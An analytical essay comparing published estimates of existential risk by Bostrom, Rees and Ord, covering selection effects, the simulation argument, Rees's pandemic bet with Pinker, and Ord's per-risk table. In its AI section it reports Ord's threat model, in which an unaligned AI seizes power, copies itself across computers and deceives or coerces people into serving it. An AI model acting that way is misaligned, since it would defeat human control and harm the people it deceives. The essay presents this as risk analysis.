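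So the argument could push the number up almost without limit, but Bostrom didn't think it did so yet. What biologists know is consistent with the hard step being behind us. It might have been the first molecules that copied themselves, or the first complex cells. These took a very long time to appear, which suggests that they were improbable but doesn't prove it. Oxygen breathing also took a long time, but only because oxygen needed hundreds of millions of years to build up. Bostrom concluded that we can't learn very much from the paradox for now. Evidence that life arose independently on another planet would change that, and he thought multicellular life would be especially bad news, since it would rule out many of the candidates for a hard step in our past.

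**Observation selection effects** are biases in evidence that arise because only some histories leave anyone to observe them. For example, life on Earth has survived for billions of years, but this may not be evidence that Earth-like planets are safe. Suppose that disasters sterilise all but one in a million of them before intelligence evolves. Any observers will still find that life survived on their own planet, because there is nobody on the sterilised planets to look. If there are enough planets for observers to evolve somewhere either way, then we are equally likely to observe our survival whether planets are safe or dangerous. The Bayes factor is then 1, so the observation should not change our estimate of the risk.

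This removes a reason for a low estimate but doesn't justify a high one. It also mostly concerns natural hazards, which Bostrom considered a small part of the total risk. And he wasn't sure that selection effects remove all the reassurance we get from having survived so far. If natural disasters were frequent, perhaps we should expect to find ourselves among more primitive humans, who hadn't yet had to survive for so long. He couldn't settle that without a solution to the reference class problem, which he didn't have. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom said only that selection effects weaken the argument from survival to some extent. He still thought extinction from natural causes extremely unlikely within a century or so, because direct evidence about asteroids, volcanoes and other hazards also suggested that the risk was low.

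The doomsday argument would sharply raise the estimate, but Bostrom thought that some of the conditions for applying it to humanity don't hold, so his 25% includes no such adjustment. Leslie's most comparable figure is therefore his initial 5%, not the 30%, though the 5% covers only extinction within five centuries.

In 2013 Bostrom suggested a related argument about civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover. If many such cycles are normal, it is odd that we find ourselves in the first one. That might make extinction more likely, but it might equally favour a transformation into something better, so it doesn't clearly raise or lower the total risk.

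The simulation argument starts from the possibility that future civilisations will have enough computing power to simulate their ancestors in detail, including their minds. If one civilisation in a thousand gets that far, and each of those simulates a million histories like ours, there would be a million simulated histories for every thousand original ones. Someone who can't tell which kind they are in should then be about 99.9% confident that theirs is simulated.

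Most people are confident that they aren't in a simulation. According to Bostrom, they must then believe either that we are almost certain never to reach the posthuman stage, or that almost no posthuman civilisation contains anyone who runs many such simulations. He called this conclusion pessimistic, and it raises the estimate of existential risk, because never reaching the posthuman stage is an existential disaster by his definition. People who decide that they are in a simulation after all have to worry that somebody will switch it off.

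How much the argument changes a person's estimate depends on how they divide their belief among the three possibilities, which the argument doesn't settle. Someone who is nearly certain that posthumans would have no interest in simulating their ancestors can accept every step and hardly change their estimate. Someone who finds that lack of interest implausible, and is also sure that we aren't simulated, should think we are almost certainly doomed. The argument is therefore compatible with total risk estimates far below or far above 25%.

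**Biases in judgment.** Much of what people hear about the future comes from fiction. Bostrom suspected that this makes us overestimate the probability of outcomes that make good stories, an effect he called *good-story bias*. For example, many films show heroes defeating an invading army of robots, but a film in which everyone suddenly died would not be entertaining. He recommended giving more credence to boring disasters and less to dramatic ones. He thought this would mainly shift probability between existential risks, and would "possibly" raise the total.

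That "possibly" seems right, because the bias can also work in the other direction. A swarm of robots that eats the biosphere and a single uploaded mind that takes over the world both make fairly good stories, and Bostrom put each at the top of its list.

The psychological research he reviewed was no more decisive. About three-quarters of motorists think they are safer than the typical driver, and in one survey 94% of sociologists thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. These results suggest that people are too optimistic about themselves, but another study found that the public overestimates many everyday health risks. Bostrom added that even firm evidence about personal risks would have to be applied carefully to the end of humanity.

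### From the arguments to the number

Bostrom then says that the indirect arguments add important constraints to the direct ones, but that he has no room to elaborate on the details. In the next sentence he says it would be unreasonable not to assign existential disaster a "substantial" probability, and in the one after that he gives the 25% figure. He doesn't weight the arguments, combine them or show how a different view of one of them would change the result.

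Someone who takes the list of hazards seriously could reasonably conclude that the risk is "substantial", but the paper gives no reason to set the floor at 25% rather than 10% or 40%. A reader who doubts that self-copying nanorobots are feasible, thinks the Great Filter is behind us, and expects posthumans to find ancestor simulations dull could settle on 5% without contradicting any of Bostrom's calculations, because the two would disagree only about how plausible the dangers are.

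Bostrom also wrote that we have no reason to think the products of advanced civilisation *won't* destroy us. The lack of such a reason means our long survival shouldn't make us confident, but it isn't evidence of a one-in-four risk.

In 2013 Bostrom gave a better argument for distrusting very low estimates, which he credited to a paper by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. Suppose a scientific analysis puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a million. Scientists sometimes make serious mistakes, so suppose also that there is a 1% chance the analysis is badly flawed, and a 10% chance of the catastrophe if it is. Those two numbers alone give a risk of 0.1%, a thousand times the original estimate. How much we trust our own reasoning therefore limits how low our estimates can reasonably go. But reaching 25% this way would take something like a 50% chance that the reassuring analysis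 is wrong and a 50% chance of disaster if it is. Few people who start from a reassuring analysis would accept both.

### Why 1% would be enough

Bostrom's main practical conclusion doesn't depend on the 25% figure, since he thought even a 1% risk would deserve serious attention. He repeated this in the 2006 essay, and both times his reason was how much would be lost.

He later estimated the size of that loss. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live here. Lowering the risk of losing that future by a millionth of one percentage point, or one part in 10<sup>8</sup>, is then worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom concluded that anyone acting from impersonal concern for humanity should usually give priority to reducing existential risk.

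That calculation depends on how much an action changes the total risk, not on the total itself. If anything, a higher total slightly weakens the case for working on any one danger, because a future saved from engineered viruses is more likely to be lost to something else.

The size of the figure matters much more to people who reject the premise about future lives. For someone who cares only about people alive today, the loss from extinction is limited, and a 25% risk is twenty-five times as serious as a 1% risk.

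The size of the probability also matters for drastic measures. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that states should be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that refuses to control dangerous nanotechnology, but only if failing to act would "with high probability" lead to existential catastrophe. A 1% chance of disaster may be a good reason to fund research, but it wouldn't meet that condition. Neither would the 25%, which is a total for all dangers and all time.

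### What Bostrom has said since 2002

Bostrom became more cautious about the number. In 2006 he wrote that any attempt to quantify existential risk involves "a large helping of subjective judgment". He also admitted that people who think the risk is high may be more likely to write books about it, which would make published estimates too alarming. He still thought it significant that everybody who had looked seriously at the question thought the risk was considerable. But he named only Leslie, Rees, the American judge Richard Posner (who gave no number) and himself, and such a bias could matter in a group that small.

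By 2013 he was describing other people's estimates, writing that 10–20% for total existential risk this century is "fairly typical" among those who have examined the issue. He added that the most reasonable estimate might be substantially higher or lower. In the *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013) he repeated the range and said that nobody can rigorously quantify the total risk.

Bostrom cited two sources for the range. One was an informal poll that he and Sandberg reported in 2008. The participants, mainly academic experts on various global catastrophic risks, gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction before the end of the century. He warned that they might not be representative of experts in general. The other was the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which used an extinction risk of 0.1% per year to set its discount rate. Over a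 hundred years that comes to 9.5%.

Two sources are weak support for "fairly typical", and the Stern figure is an assumption in an economic calculation, not a finding from a study of extinction. Both figures also leave out disasters that people survive. If they are accurate for extinction, total existential risk should be at least as high.

The range doesn't contradict the earlier floor, because it covers only one century. A 20% risk this century, combined with a risk of about 6% for all the time afterwards, gives 25% overall. If the risk this century is 10%, the later risk has to be about 17%. So Bostrom could have accepted the typical estimates in 2013 without withdrawing what he wrote in 2002. But his tone had changed. In 2002 he called estimates below 25% misguided, and in 2013 he said the truth might be well above or well below what most people in the field believed.

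He doesn't seem to have published a new estimate of the total risk since. The New Yorker's profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) noted that he "rarely makes concrete predictions". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asks how soon people should develop superintelligence if they consider only the interests of those already alive. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The probabilities in his models are inputs that he varies, not forecasts. This time he set the simulation hypothesis aside as one of several "arcane considerations". When he posted the paper online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He had also planned to work out which timing would minimise existential risk, but he left that for a later paper, which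 he said he might never write.

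## Rees's even odds that civilisation survives the century

Of the four estimates, only Rees's is about an event that people could survive and perhaps recover from. In the prologue to *Our Final Century* (2003), published in the US as *Our Final Hour*, he put the odds that our present civilisation will last to the end of the century at "no better than fifty-fifty". Headlines such as Salon's *British astrophysicist warns humanity has 50 percent chance of surviving* misreport this as humanity's chance of survival. In a lecture on the world in 2050 and beyond (*Martin Rees*, 2014), Rees recalled that he had thought we would be lucky to avoid "devastating setbacks".

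Rees has described the event in different ways. In the book, civilisation fails to survive. In the interview with Vision, he gave a 50% chance of a setback "as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war". Nearly ten years after the book, when the science and technology site io9 asked him about the odds, he spoke of something that would "significantly set back civilization".

These events are not equally likely. A pandemic could kill fifty million people and undo years of economic growth while every large country kept its government, universities and power grid. That would be a significant setback but not the end of civilisation. So a person could accept even odds of a significant setback and still put the loss of civilisation at 10% or less. Rees doesn't seem to have separated the two. His comparison with nuclear war is probably the best guide to what he meant in 2003, since he used it to explain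 the figure that year or soon after.

### Why Rees thought the odds were so poor

During the Cold War, only a handful of leaders could have destroyed civilisation. Rees's main argument is that biotechnology and computing will give comparable power to small groups, and eventually to individuals. A hydrogen bomb requires large, specialised facilities that are hard to hide, whereas a biologist can modify a virus with small, ordinary equipment with many legitimate uses.

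*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article Rees wrote with Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, gives two examples of risky virus research. In 2011 research groups in the Netherlands and the United States found it surprisingly easy to make the H5N1 influenza virus both more virulent and more transmissible. In 2018 a Canadian team reported synthesising the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that somebody could also make smallpox. Governments can forbid such work, but Rees expects them to enforce the ban worldwide about as well as they enforce drug laws.

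Rees worries less about terrorists with clear political aims, because they can't predict whom a released virus will kill. His "worst nightmare" is an eco-fanatic who thinks there are a few billion too many people and doesn't care who dies. An accident could be just as bad. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey and caused a serious outbreak.

In the most extreme case, Rees imagined millions of people who could each set off a doomsday machine. He doubted that the world could ever reach that point, just as nobody could finish a very tall house of cards. He thought civilisation would fail earlier and more gradually. In an essay for Times Higher Education in April 2003, he described repeated attacks, each as severe as the worst terrorism of the time. The media would amplify the shock, people would realise that nobody could prevent the next attack, and eventually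 "society corrodes and regresses".

If Rees is right, no single attacker needs the means to destroy civilisation. But he didn't say how many attacks it would take, and this is probably the weakest step in his case. Several countries have lived through decades of terrorism without regressing very far, though the attacks were mostly much smaller than the ones he had in mind.

Rees also thinks disasters now spread further than they used to. Rees (2019), in *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, lists power grids, air traffic control, international finance and just-in-time delivery among the networks whose rare breakdowns could cascade around the world, as the 2008 financial crisis did. English villages kept functioning after the Black Death had killed half their people, but Rees thought modern societies would face serious unrest as soon as patients overwhelmed the hospitals, before 1% of the population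 had died.

Covid-19 tested that prediction the following year. It overwhelmed hospitals in many cities and disrupted schools and factories, but no large country came close to breaking down. This suggests that modern societies are sturdier than Rees feared, though a virus that killed far more people of working age would be a harder test.

Rees takes little comfort from the fact that we avoided a nuclear war. In the prologue he reported that some experts put the total risk over the Cold War as high as 50%. In the 2014 lecture he said that an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe arrives about once in ten million years, and that the yearly risk of nuclear war had been about 10,000 times as high. Together these imply a nuclear risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year, or 4% over forty years, whereas a total of 50% would require about 1.7% per year. If Rees's comparison is right, we were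 likely to survive the Cold War, and the case that we were lucky is much weaker than the experts' figure implies. He thinks the danger could return later this century if new superpowers confront each other.

Environmental pressure adds to these threats. A larger and more demanding population strains supplies of food and water, as does a warmer climate. Rees admits that the forecasts of the 1970s were wrong, but thinks the disasters they described may only be delayed. He saw little risk of a climate catastrophe before 2050. Political instability may come sooner. In 2019 he pointed out that people in poor countries now know from the internet what they are missing, and called this "a portent for disaffection". That would make his main worry worse, because one disaffected person could start a pandemic.

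Unlike Leslie, Rees doesn't seem to have relied on the doomsday argument. Campbell (2003), reviewing *Our Final Century*, reports that the argument didn't entirely convince Rees, who still found it hard to say what was wrong with it.

### How small chances add up

Rees wrote that a threat which seems modest in any one year "mounts up if it persists for decades". He gave no calculation with this remark, so the one that follows is an illustration.

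Suppose that *n* people are able to cause a worldwide disaster, and that each has the same small chance *p* of doing so in any given year, through malice or by mistake. If they act independently, the chance that none of them causes a disaster in a hundred years is (1 − *p*)<sup>100*n*</sup>. Subtracting this from one gives the chance of at least one disaster. If *p* is one in ten million, the results are:

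| People able to cause a disaster | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% |

The chance of a disaster reaches 50% at about 70,000 people. So even if nearly everyone is careful and decent, a disaster becomes likely once enough people are able to cause one.

But nobody knows *n* or *p* to within a factor of ten. If *p* is one in a billion, a million people produce a chance of only 10%. They also wouldn't really act independently, because governments would probably clamp down on everyone after the first disaster or near miss. A worldwide disaster need not end civilisation, either. If one in ten did, the expected number of disasters in the century would have to be about seven for civilisation's chance of surviving to fall to 50%. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called Rees's figure eye-catching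 but "pretty much guesswork", which seems fair.

### Tickell's faith in good sense

Crispin Tickell, a former British diplomat, wrote in his 2003 review that he had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense" than Rees, at least once people recognise the problems. He agreed that population growth, pollution and climate change were getting worse, but he didn't think they put civilisation at risk. He conceded that it might take "a catastrophe or two" before anyone acted radically.

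This reply is reasonable for the environment, where the outcome depends on what most people and governments do, but less convincing for engineered viruses. In the calculation above, a disaster may be likely even if all but one person in ten million behave sensibly in a given year. Tickell himself considered terrorists and careless scientists far harder to deal with than governments, and saw no easy answers.

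With good sense, people could still limit how many have access to dangerous technology, or make it easier to catch the few who would misuse it. According to Campbell, Rees's main suggestion was that people may have to accept far more intrusive surveillance. Ingenuity can also limit the damage afterwards. Scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines within a year, a feat that Rees and Pinker rank among our greatest scientific achievements. That is good evidence for Tickell's view, although the virus had killed well over a million people by then.

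Tickell also mentioned that about thirty urban societies have developed since the last ice age and that only ours remains. He drew no conclusion about the odds from this. It is one of the few relevant frequencies anyone has offered, and it isn't encouraging, but it is hard to turn into a probability for this century because he gave no dates and the earlier societies were regional, while ours is global.

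### The wager with Steven Pinker

In 2002 Rees also staked $1,000 on Long Bets, a website for public wagers about the future. He bet that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin before the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other* quotes the terms of the bet, under which casualties should ideally include people who need hospital treatment. *Smile!*, a review in New York Press, quotes a stricter version from the book, in which the event "will have killed a million people". *Doomsday prophet places a bet against the odds*, a profile in the South China Morning Post, reports that Rees hoped to lose but expected to win.

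His confidence about the bet allows a rough check on his even odds for civilisation. Suppose he thought an event like the one he bet on was slightly more likely than not within 18 years. At that rate, on average about four would occur by 2100. For these events alone to produce even odds, nearly one in five would have to bring down civilisation. An event with only a million casualties is much too small to do that, so most of Rees's 50% must come from far larger disasters, other causes, or the gradual corrosion he described.

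Pinker accepted the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. He had written two books about long-term declines in violence, disease and poverty.

Rees predicted that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He was thinking of "individual weirdos" like those who write computer viruses, as well as organised terrorists. Some colleagues who knew more biology thought a catastrophe was even more likely than he did.

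Pinker argued that people overestimate such risks because they can easily imagine them, and because pessimists sound responsible while optimists sound naive. Past predictions of doom had all failed, including the one about the Y2K computer bug. Very few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. A lone evil genius rarely succeeds at a difficult technical project, and complicated plots tend to fail because someone blunders, defects or gets caught.

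Those last points are good reasons to think *p* is tiny for deliberate attacks, but an accident doesn't require malice or exceptional skill. The record of failed predictions also deserves some weight. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, but an event with a million casualties would leave plenty of witnesses, so an observation selection effect can't explain why nobody had seen one. But the technology Rees feared was too new to have much of a record.

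*The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready*, a 2021 column in The Star, cited a Johns Hopkins figure of about 1.8 million Covid-19 deaths in 2020 and declared that Rees had clearly won the bet. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had jumped to humans from an animal or leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Pinker and Rees agreed that a leak would count as a win for Rees.

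When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, but the two men agreed to wait for clearer evidence. In 2022 they settled on a rule, which the science writer Matt Ridley described in the Spectator in December 2024. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of eleven listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. About three weeks before the deadline, none had. Ridley expected Rees to pay, though he believed Rees had really won.

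Pinker told Ridley that he would probably win, but put the probability of a leak at 0.6. Rees also thought a leak was more likely than not. The rule therefore favoured Pinker even though he and Rees both thought that Rees's prediction had probably come true. In *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, Pinker (2024) explained that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, which they had taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. He added that winning would not resolve the scientific question.

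The origin of COVID-19 is still an open question. Members of a World Health Organization advisory group reported in June 2025 that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that some of their requests for information had not been met, according to their article in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID’s origins*.

Knowing for certain whether the virus leaked would reveal little about civilisation's chances of survival. If it did leak, Rees was right that a small group's mistake can harm the whole world. But the pandemic far exceeded the threshold he had set for the bet, and civilisation survived it.

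### What Rees has said since

Rees seems never to have revised the number. When io9 asked about the odds, he replied, "It's about the same." Since less of the century remained, the same odds implied a slightly higher risk per year. Even odds over the 97 years from 2003 to 2100 correspond to a constant *hazard rate* (the chance of the event in a given year if it hasn't happened yet) of about 0.7%. At that rate, the risk for the rest of the century would have fallen to about 46% after ten years. Rees told io9 that the threats were growing, which would explain why his figure hadn't fallen.

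Civilisation's survival since 2003 is only weak evidence about whether Rees was right. At a constant hazard rate, his even odds imply about an 85% chance of surviving until 2026, while a 10% risk over the whole period implies about a 98% chance. Survival therefore favours the 10% estimate by a Bayes factor of only about 1.15. If the risk is rising, as Rees believes, the factor is even closer to 1.

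In later years he mostly described the danger in words rather than numbers. In 2018 he published *On the Future*, and the interviewer for Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future* suggested that he had become more optimistic. Rees answered that extinction was very unlikely, but that he expected "a bumpy ride through this century" and that we would be lucky to avoid major setbacks to our civilisation. He also told the Sunday Times, in an interview excerpted by his Cambridge research centre, CSER, that we would be lucky to escape "at least some catastrophic setbacks", such as social disruptions.

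"Lucky to avoid" suggests he still thought setbacks more likely than not. But social disruption is much less severe than the end of civilisation, so his later statements are compatible with a much lower probability for the event in the book. He didn't say whether he had changed his mind about that event or was describing the same worry more mildly.

Rees agreed with Pinker that most people are better off than in any previous era, but he gave Undark two reasons for not sharing Pinker's optimism about the future. The first was that society is increasingly exposed to improbable but immensely disruptive events, and people grow complacent because these haven't happened yet. The second, a moral one, was that modern technology could provide a good life for everyone but doesn't, whereas medieval people could have done little to improve their miserable lives.

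In January 2023 the House of Lords debated a committee report on extreme risks that Rees had helped to write. Rees (2023), in *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, told the chamber that the country was still in denial about "newly emergent mega-threats". He said that the likelihood and impact of cyberattacks, cascading infrastructure failures and accidental nuclear war were rising every year. He criticised the government's risk register for giving probabilities only for the next two years, and wanted it to plan perhaps twenty years ahead. He asked for a more rigorous assessment of which scenarios were most probable, but gave no probability himself.

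Rees is now 84 and no longer Astronomer Royal. In November 2026, Fox reported Rees's view that evidence of alien life could emerge within 10 to 20 years (*Martin Rees*, 2026). The same month, Yetman was still citing Rees's even odds from 2003 (*A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, 2026).

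## How Ord arrived at one in six

Of the four authors, only Ord published a separate probability for each danger. A reader who rejects one of his estimates can remove it and see what risk remains, which isn't possible with Leslie's 30% or Bostrom's 25%. The table below lists all the estimates from *The Precipice*, each giving the chance that a danger will cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years.

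| Danger | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
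| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **All human-made risks** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |

"Unaligned" AI is AI whose goals conflict with human values. Ord put naturally arising pandemics among the human-made risks because human activity affects how often new diseases emerge and how far they spread.

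Ord explained most of these numbers to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview released the same week as the book. He called them his own subjective estimates and said he had tried to keep them apart from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book. He also said that he dates a catastrophe by the point of no return rather than by when people die. If emissions this century made it certain that civilisation would collapse for good in 2300, he would count that as a catastrophe of this century.

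### Natural risks

Humans have been around for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each of them, our chance of getting this far would have been 0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about 1 in 500 million, so the true risk must be much lower. According to *Summary of the Precipice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, this reasoning means we can be extremely confident that the risk is below 0.34% per century, and the best guess is that it is below 0.05%. At 0.34%, humanity would have had only about a one in a thousand chance of lasting this long. The argument also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

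These are upper limits, and Ord's total of 1 in 10,000 is a fifth of 0.05%. Almost all of it comes from supervolcanoes. The chance of a supervolcanic eruption is about 1 in 200 per century, so Ord's estimate implies a 2% chance that an eruption would cause an existential catastrophe. At that eruption rate, humans have already lived through about ten. If each had a 2% chance of wiping us out, we would still survive all ten 82% of the time, so our survival fits Ord's figure but would fit a much lower one equally well.

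Astronomers have much better data on asteroids. In an average century, the chance that one at least 10 kilometres across hits the Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million. For the coming century it is below 1 in 150 million, because astronomers think they have found all the nearby ones and none is on course to hit us. Large comets are harder to detect and deflect. Even with the asteroid data, Ord had to judge whether humanity would survive an impact.

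Bostrom had worried that observation selection effects weaken arguments from survival. Ord answered that in a very dangerous universe, nearly all observers would find themselves much earlier in their species' history than we do, so the length of our survival is still some evidence about the risk. Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected that a much younger humanity might not have been clever enough to ask the question. Ord admitted that this was a complication and that some theories of observation selection would pose problems for his argument.

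The survival record is also a weaker guide to collapse than to extinction. Cities and writing have existed for only about 50 centuries, so the same method limits the risk of collapse to about 2% per century. Industry has existed for only two centuries, which limits the risk to about 50%. Ord takes some comfort in civilisation having arisen independently more than five times, which suggests that survivors could rebuild it. None of this affects the total much, because even if natural risks were ten times as high as he thinks, they would add only about 0.1 percentage points.

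### Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage

Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war is the product of a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. Before he did the research, he had expected a higher figure. According to a review of *The Precipice* in *The New York Review of Books*, a reasonable estimate is that the explosions and firestorms would kill 250 million people. Spreading deadly fallout over the whole planet would take about ten times as many weapons as exist now.

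The greatest danger in a nuclear war is nuclear winter, in which soot blocks the sunlight and crops fail around the world. The scientists who now study it don't claim that it would cause extinction, though one might expect them to be the most alarmed. Ord thinks that New Zealand, for example, could keep an industrial society going. He said in another podcast that he guessed humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war.

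He kept the 2% because scientists may have missed something. Nobody suggested nuclear winter until about 38 years after the first atomic bombs, so there may be other effects nobody has thought of. A future arms race could also produce far larger arsenals than today's.

His reasoning about climate change is similar. He had hoped to show that it posed hardly any existential risk, but this was harder than he expected. According to a paper in *Nature*, no amount of carbon dioxide could boil away the oceans, as probably happened on Venus. Scientists are a little less sure they can rule out a milder version with about 40°C of warming. Estimates of ordinary warming are also very uncertain. Scientists give only about a two-thirds chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by between 1.5 and 4.5°C.

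Ord looked at warming of up to 20°C and found that large areas would still be habitable. He knows of no plausible way for climate change to cause extinction or permanent collapse. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 comes mainly from the possibility that the models have missed a way this could happen.

That may also explain the third estimate of 1 in 1,000, for dangers such as overpopulation, resource depletion and the loss of other species. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird, writing as MichaelA, was surprised that Ord rated these as highly as nuclear war and ten times as highly as natural pandemics. Aird suspected that the estimate was too high but admitted he had no real argument for this. The estimate does look odd given Ord's own finding that losing every pollinator would reduce crop production by only 3 to 8%. Ord seems to assign about 1 in 1,000 to any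 huge and unprecedented change when he can't find a way for it to end our future but isn't sure that none exists.

Ord thinks war adds much more to existential risk than his low figure for nuclear war. He estimates that if we could be certain of avoiding war between great powers, total existential risk would fall by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points, which is 17 times his estimate for nuclear war. Most of the benefit would come from better cooperation against the other dangers and from building fewer weapons. He calls indirect causes like great-power war *risk factors*. Climate change is another, contributing very roughly 0.1 to 1 percentage points, though Ord says researchers at CSER consider it much more important than he does. The table's total already includes these amounts, because a war that leads to an engineered pandemic counts as a pandemic.

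### Engineered pandemics

Ord considers an engineered pandemic more than 300 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as a natural one. His main reason is that someone who designs a disease as a weapon can try to make it as deadly as possible, whereas natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing the host often doesn't help them do so.

Ord thinks little of the risk comes from scientists who make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, since the results are only somewhat worse than the wild strains. That leaves military programmes and small groups that want to kill everyone. These groups are much weaker than armies, but he expects them to account for more of the risk over the century because biological techniques spread quickly. With recent inventions such as CRISPR gene editing, he said, students could repeat the work of leading scientists about a year later.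 He has little faith in the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. It had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

Rees made much the same argument about small groups, but Ord also has to show how a disease could cause an existential catastrophe, which would take far more damage than killing millions. He did not explain this publicly. When Wiblin asked how much he had held back while writing about it, Ord answered "quite a lot", because a list of the worst possibilities could help someone carry them out. He also said that people shouldn't simply trust those who say they have heard frightening things. Withholding the details is fair, but it makes his 1 in 30 estimate very hard to check. Ord didn't break the estimate down in the interview as he did with nuclear war.

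### Artificial intelligence

Ord did split his estimate for AI into two parts:

chance of AI surpassing humans within 100 years × chance of catastrophe if it does = 50% × 20% = 10%

Ord based the 50% on his own knowledge of the field, the typical view of AI experts and surveys of the public, which he said all gave about the same answer. That figure may have been too low even then. A 2016 survey of three hundred leading AI researchers, cited in The New York Review of Books, gave even odds of machines exceeding human intelligence within four decades, so the odds for a whole century should have been better than even. If the chance is really 90% and the 20% stays the same, the risk from AI rises to 18% and the total to about 25%.

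The 20% is harder to support. Ord starts by observing that humans, not orangutans or blackbirds, decide what happens on Earth because of our intelligence and our ability to communicate and cooperate. If we build something more intelligent, we may lose that position. People would have to give the AI the right goals to keep the future good by our standards, and Ord says the researchers working on this find it extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful.

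Koehler thought a 20% chance of catastrophe was a strong claim, because people would be bringing about something nobody wants, and surely they wouldn't switch the machine on if the danger were obvious. Ord replied that the evidence will probably stay ambiguous. Some developers will put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and those who think it's small will go ahead under economic or military pressure.

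This is a good reason not to assume that the risk is close to zero, but it doesn't favour 20% over 5% or 60%. Ord once put the chance that humans stop being in charge at "somewhere between 5% and 95%". With his 50% for the first step, that range would give a risk from AI of between 2.5% and 47.5%. In the book he called the argument for AI risk the "most speculative case for a major risk".

Ord rejects the idea that a claim like this should start from a tiny probability until someone proves it. He thinks that attitude may help scientists avoid false discoveries, but that a rational person shouldn't form a credence that way. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that an estimate of 2% was "not all that different" from his own. Moving from 2% to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about 5, and moving from 1% to 10% takes about 11. Neither requires overwhelming evidence, but a modest argument against the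 risk should also have a large effect on Ord's number.

Ord's estimate for AI, his largest for any single risk, is not an estimate of extinction, and neither is his total. A catastrophe from AI need not kill anyone. Ord said he wasn't claiming that AI was an extinction risk, since even a system that went badly wrong might find humans too interesting to destroy. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* reports that he compares the danger to an extremely powerful totalitarian, not to a robot army. Such a system could copy itself onto millions of computers and pay, threaten or deceive people into doing physical work for it. Humanity might survive under its control, with no say over the future.

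Ord's discussion of the 10% mostly concerns an AI that seizes power to pursue its own goals, and Aird asked what else the estimate covers. An AI might also make a catastrophic mistake while trying to do what people want, faithfully obey a tyrant, or follow values that humanity would reject after more thought. Less capable systems could do harm indirectly, for example by making nuclear deterrence less stable. Ord mentions a gradual handover of power to AI and deliberate misuse as "other threats", without saying whether his estimate includes them.

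Aird pointed out that if Ord left them out, either he thought they were negligible or the true risk from AI is higher than 10%. It seems unlikely that he thought they were negligible, since his table includes a risk of one in a billion. Some of them may be elsewhere in the table, since a tyranny that relies on AI could count as one of the dystopias under "other human-made risks".

### Unforeseen and other human-made risks

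Ord's estimates for "other human-made risks" and "unforeseen" risks add up to 5.3%, more than he gives to engineered pandemics. "Other human-made risks" consist of dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, hostile aliens and radical scientific experiments. "Unforeseen" risks are those nobody has thought of yet.

Aird was surprised that both were so high compared with nuclear war. Since the 2% for other risks covers only five dangers, at least one must have a probability of 0.4% or more, four times Ord's figure for nuclear war. Aird guessed that dystopias and nanotechnology were the main ones. Ord doesn't seem to have replied to the post.

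Ord explained the 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks in the interview. He argued that people 50 or 100 years ago would have found it very hard to predict the risks that worry us now, so we shouldn't assume we have already found most of the danger. This fits his argument at the start of the book that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom. He also asked why the figure wasn't higher, and said that maybe he had "less ability to defend in that direction". Koehler suggested that a century is fairly short. Ord thought that could be right, and added that humanity may get better at handling all risks, including unknown ones.

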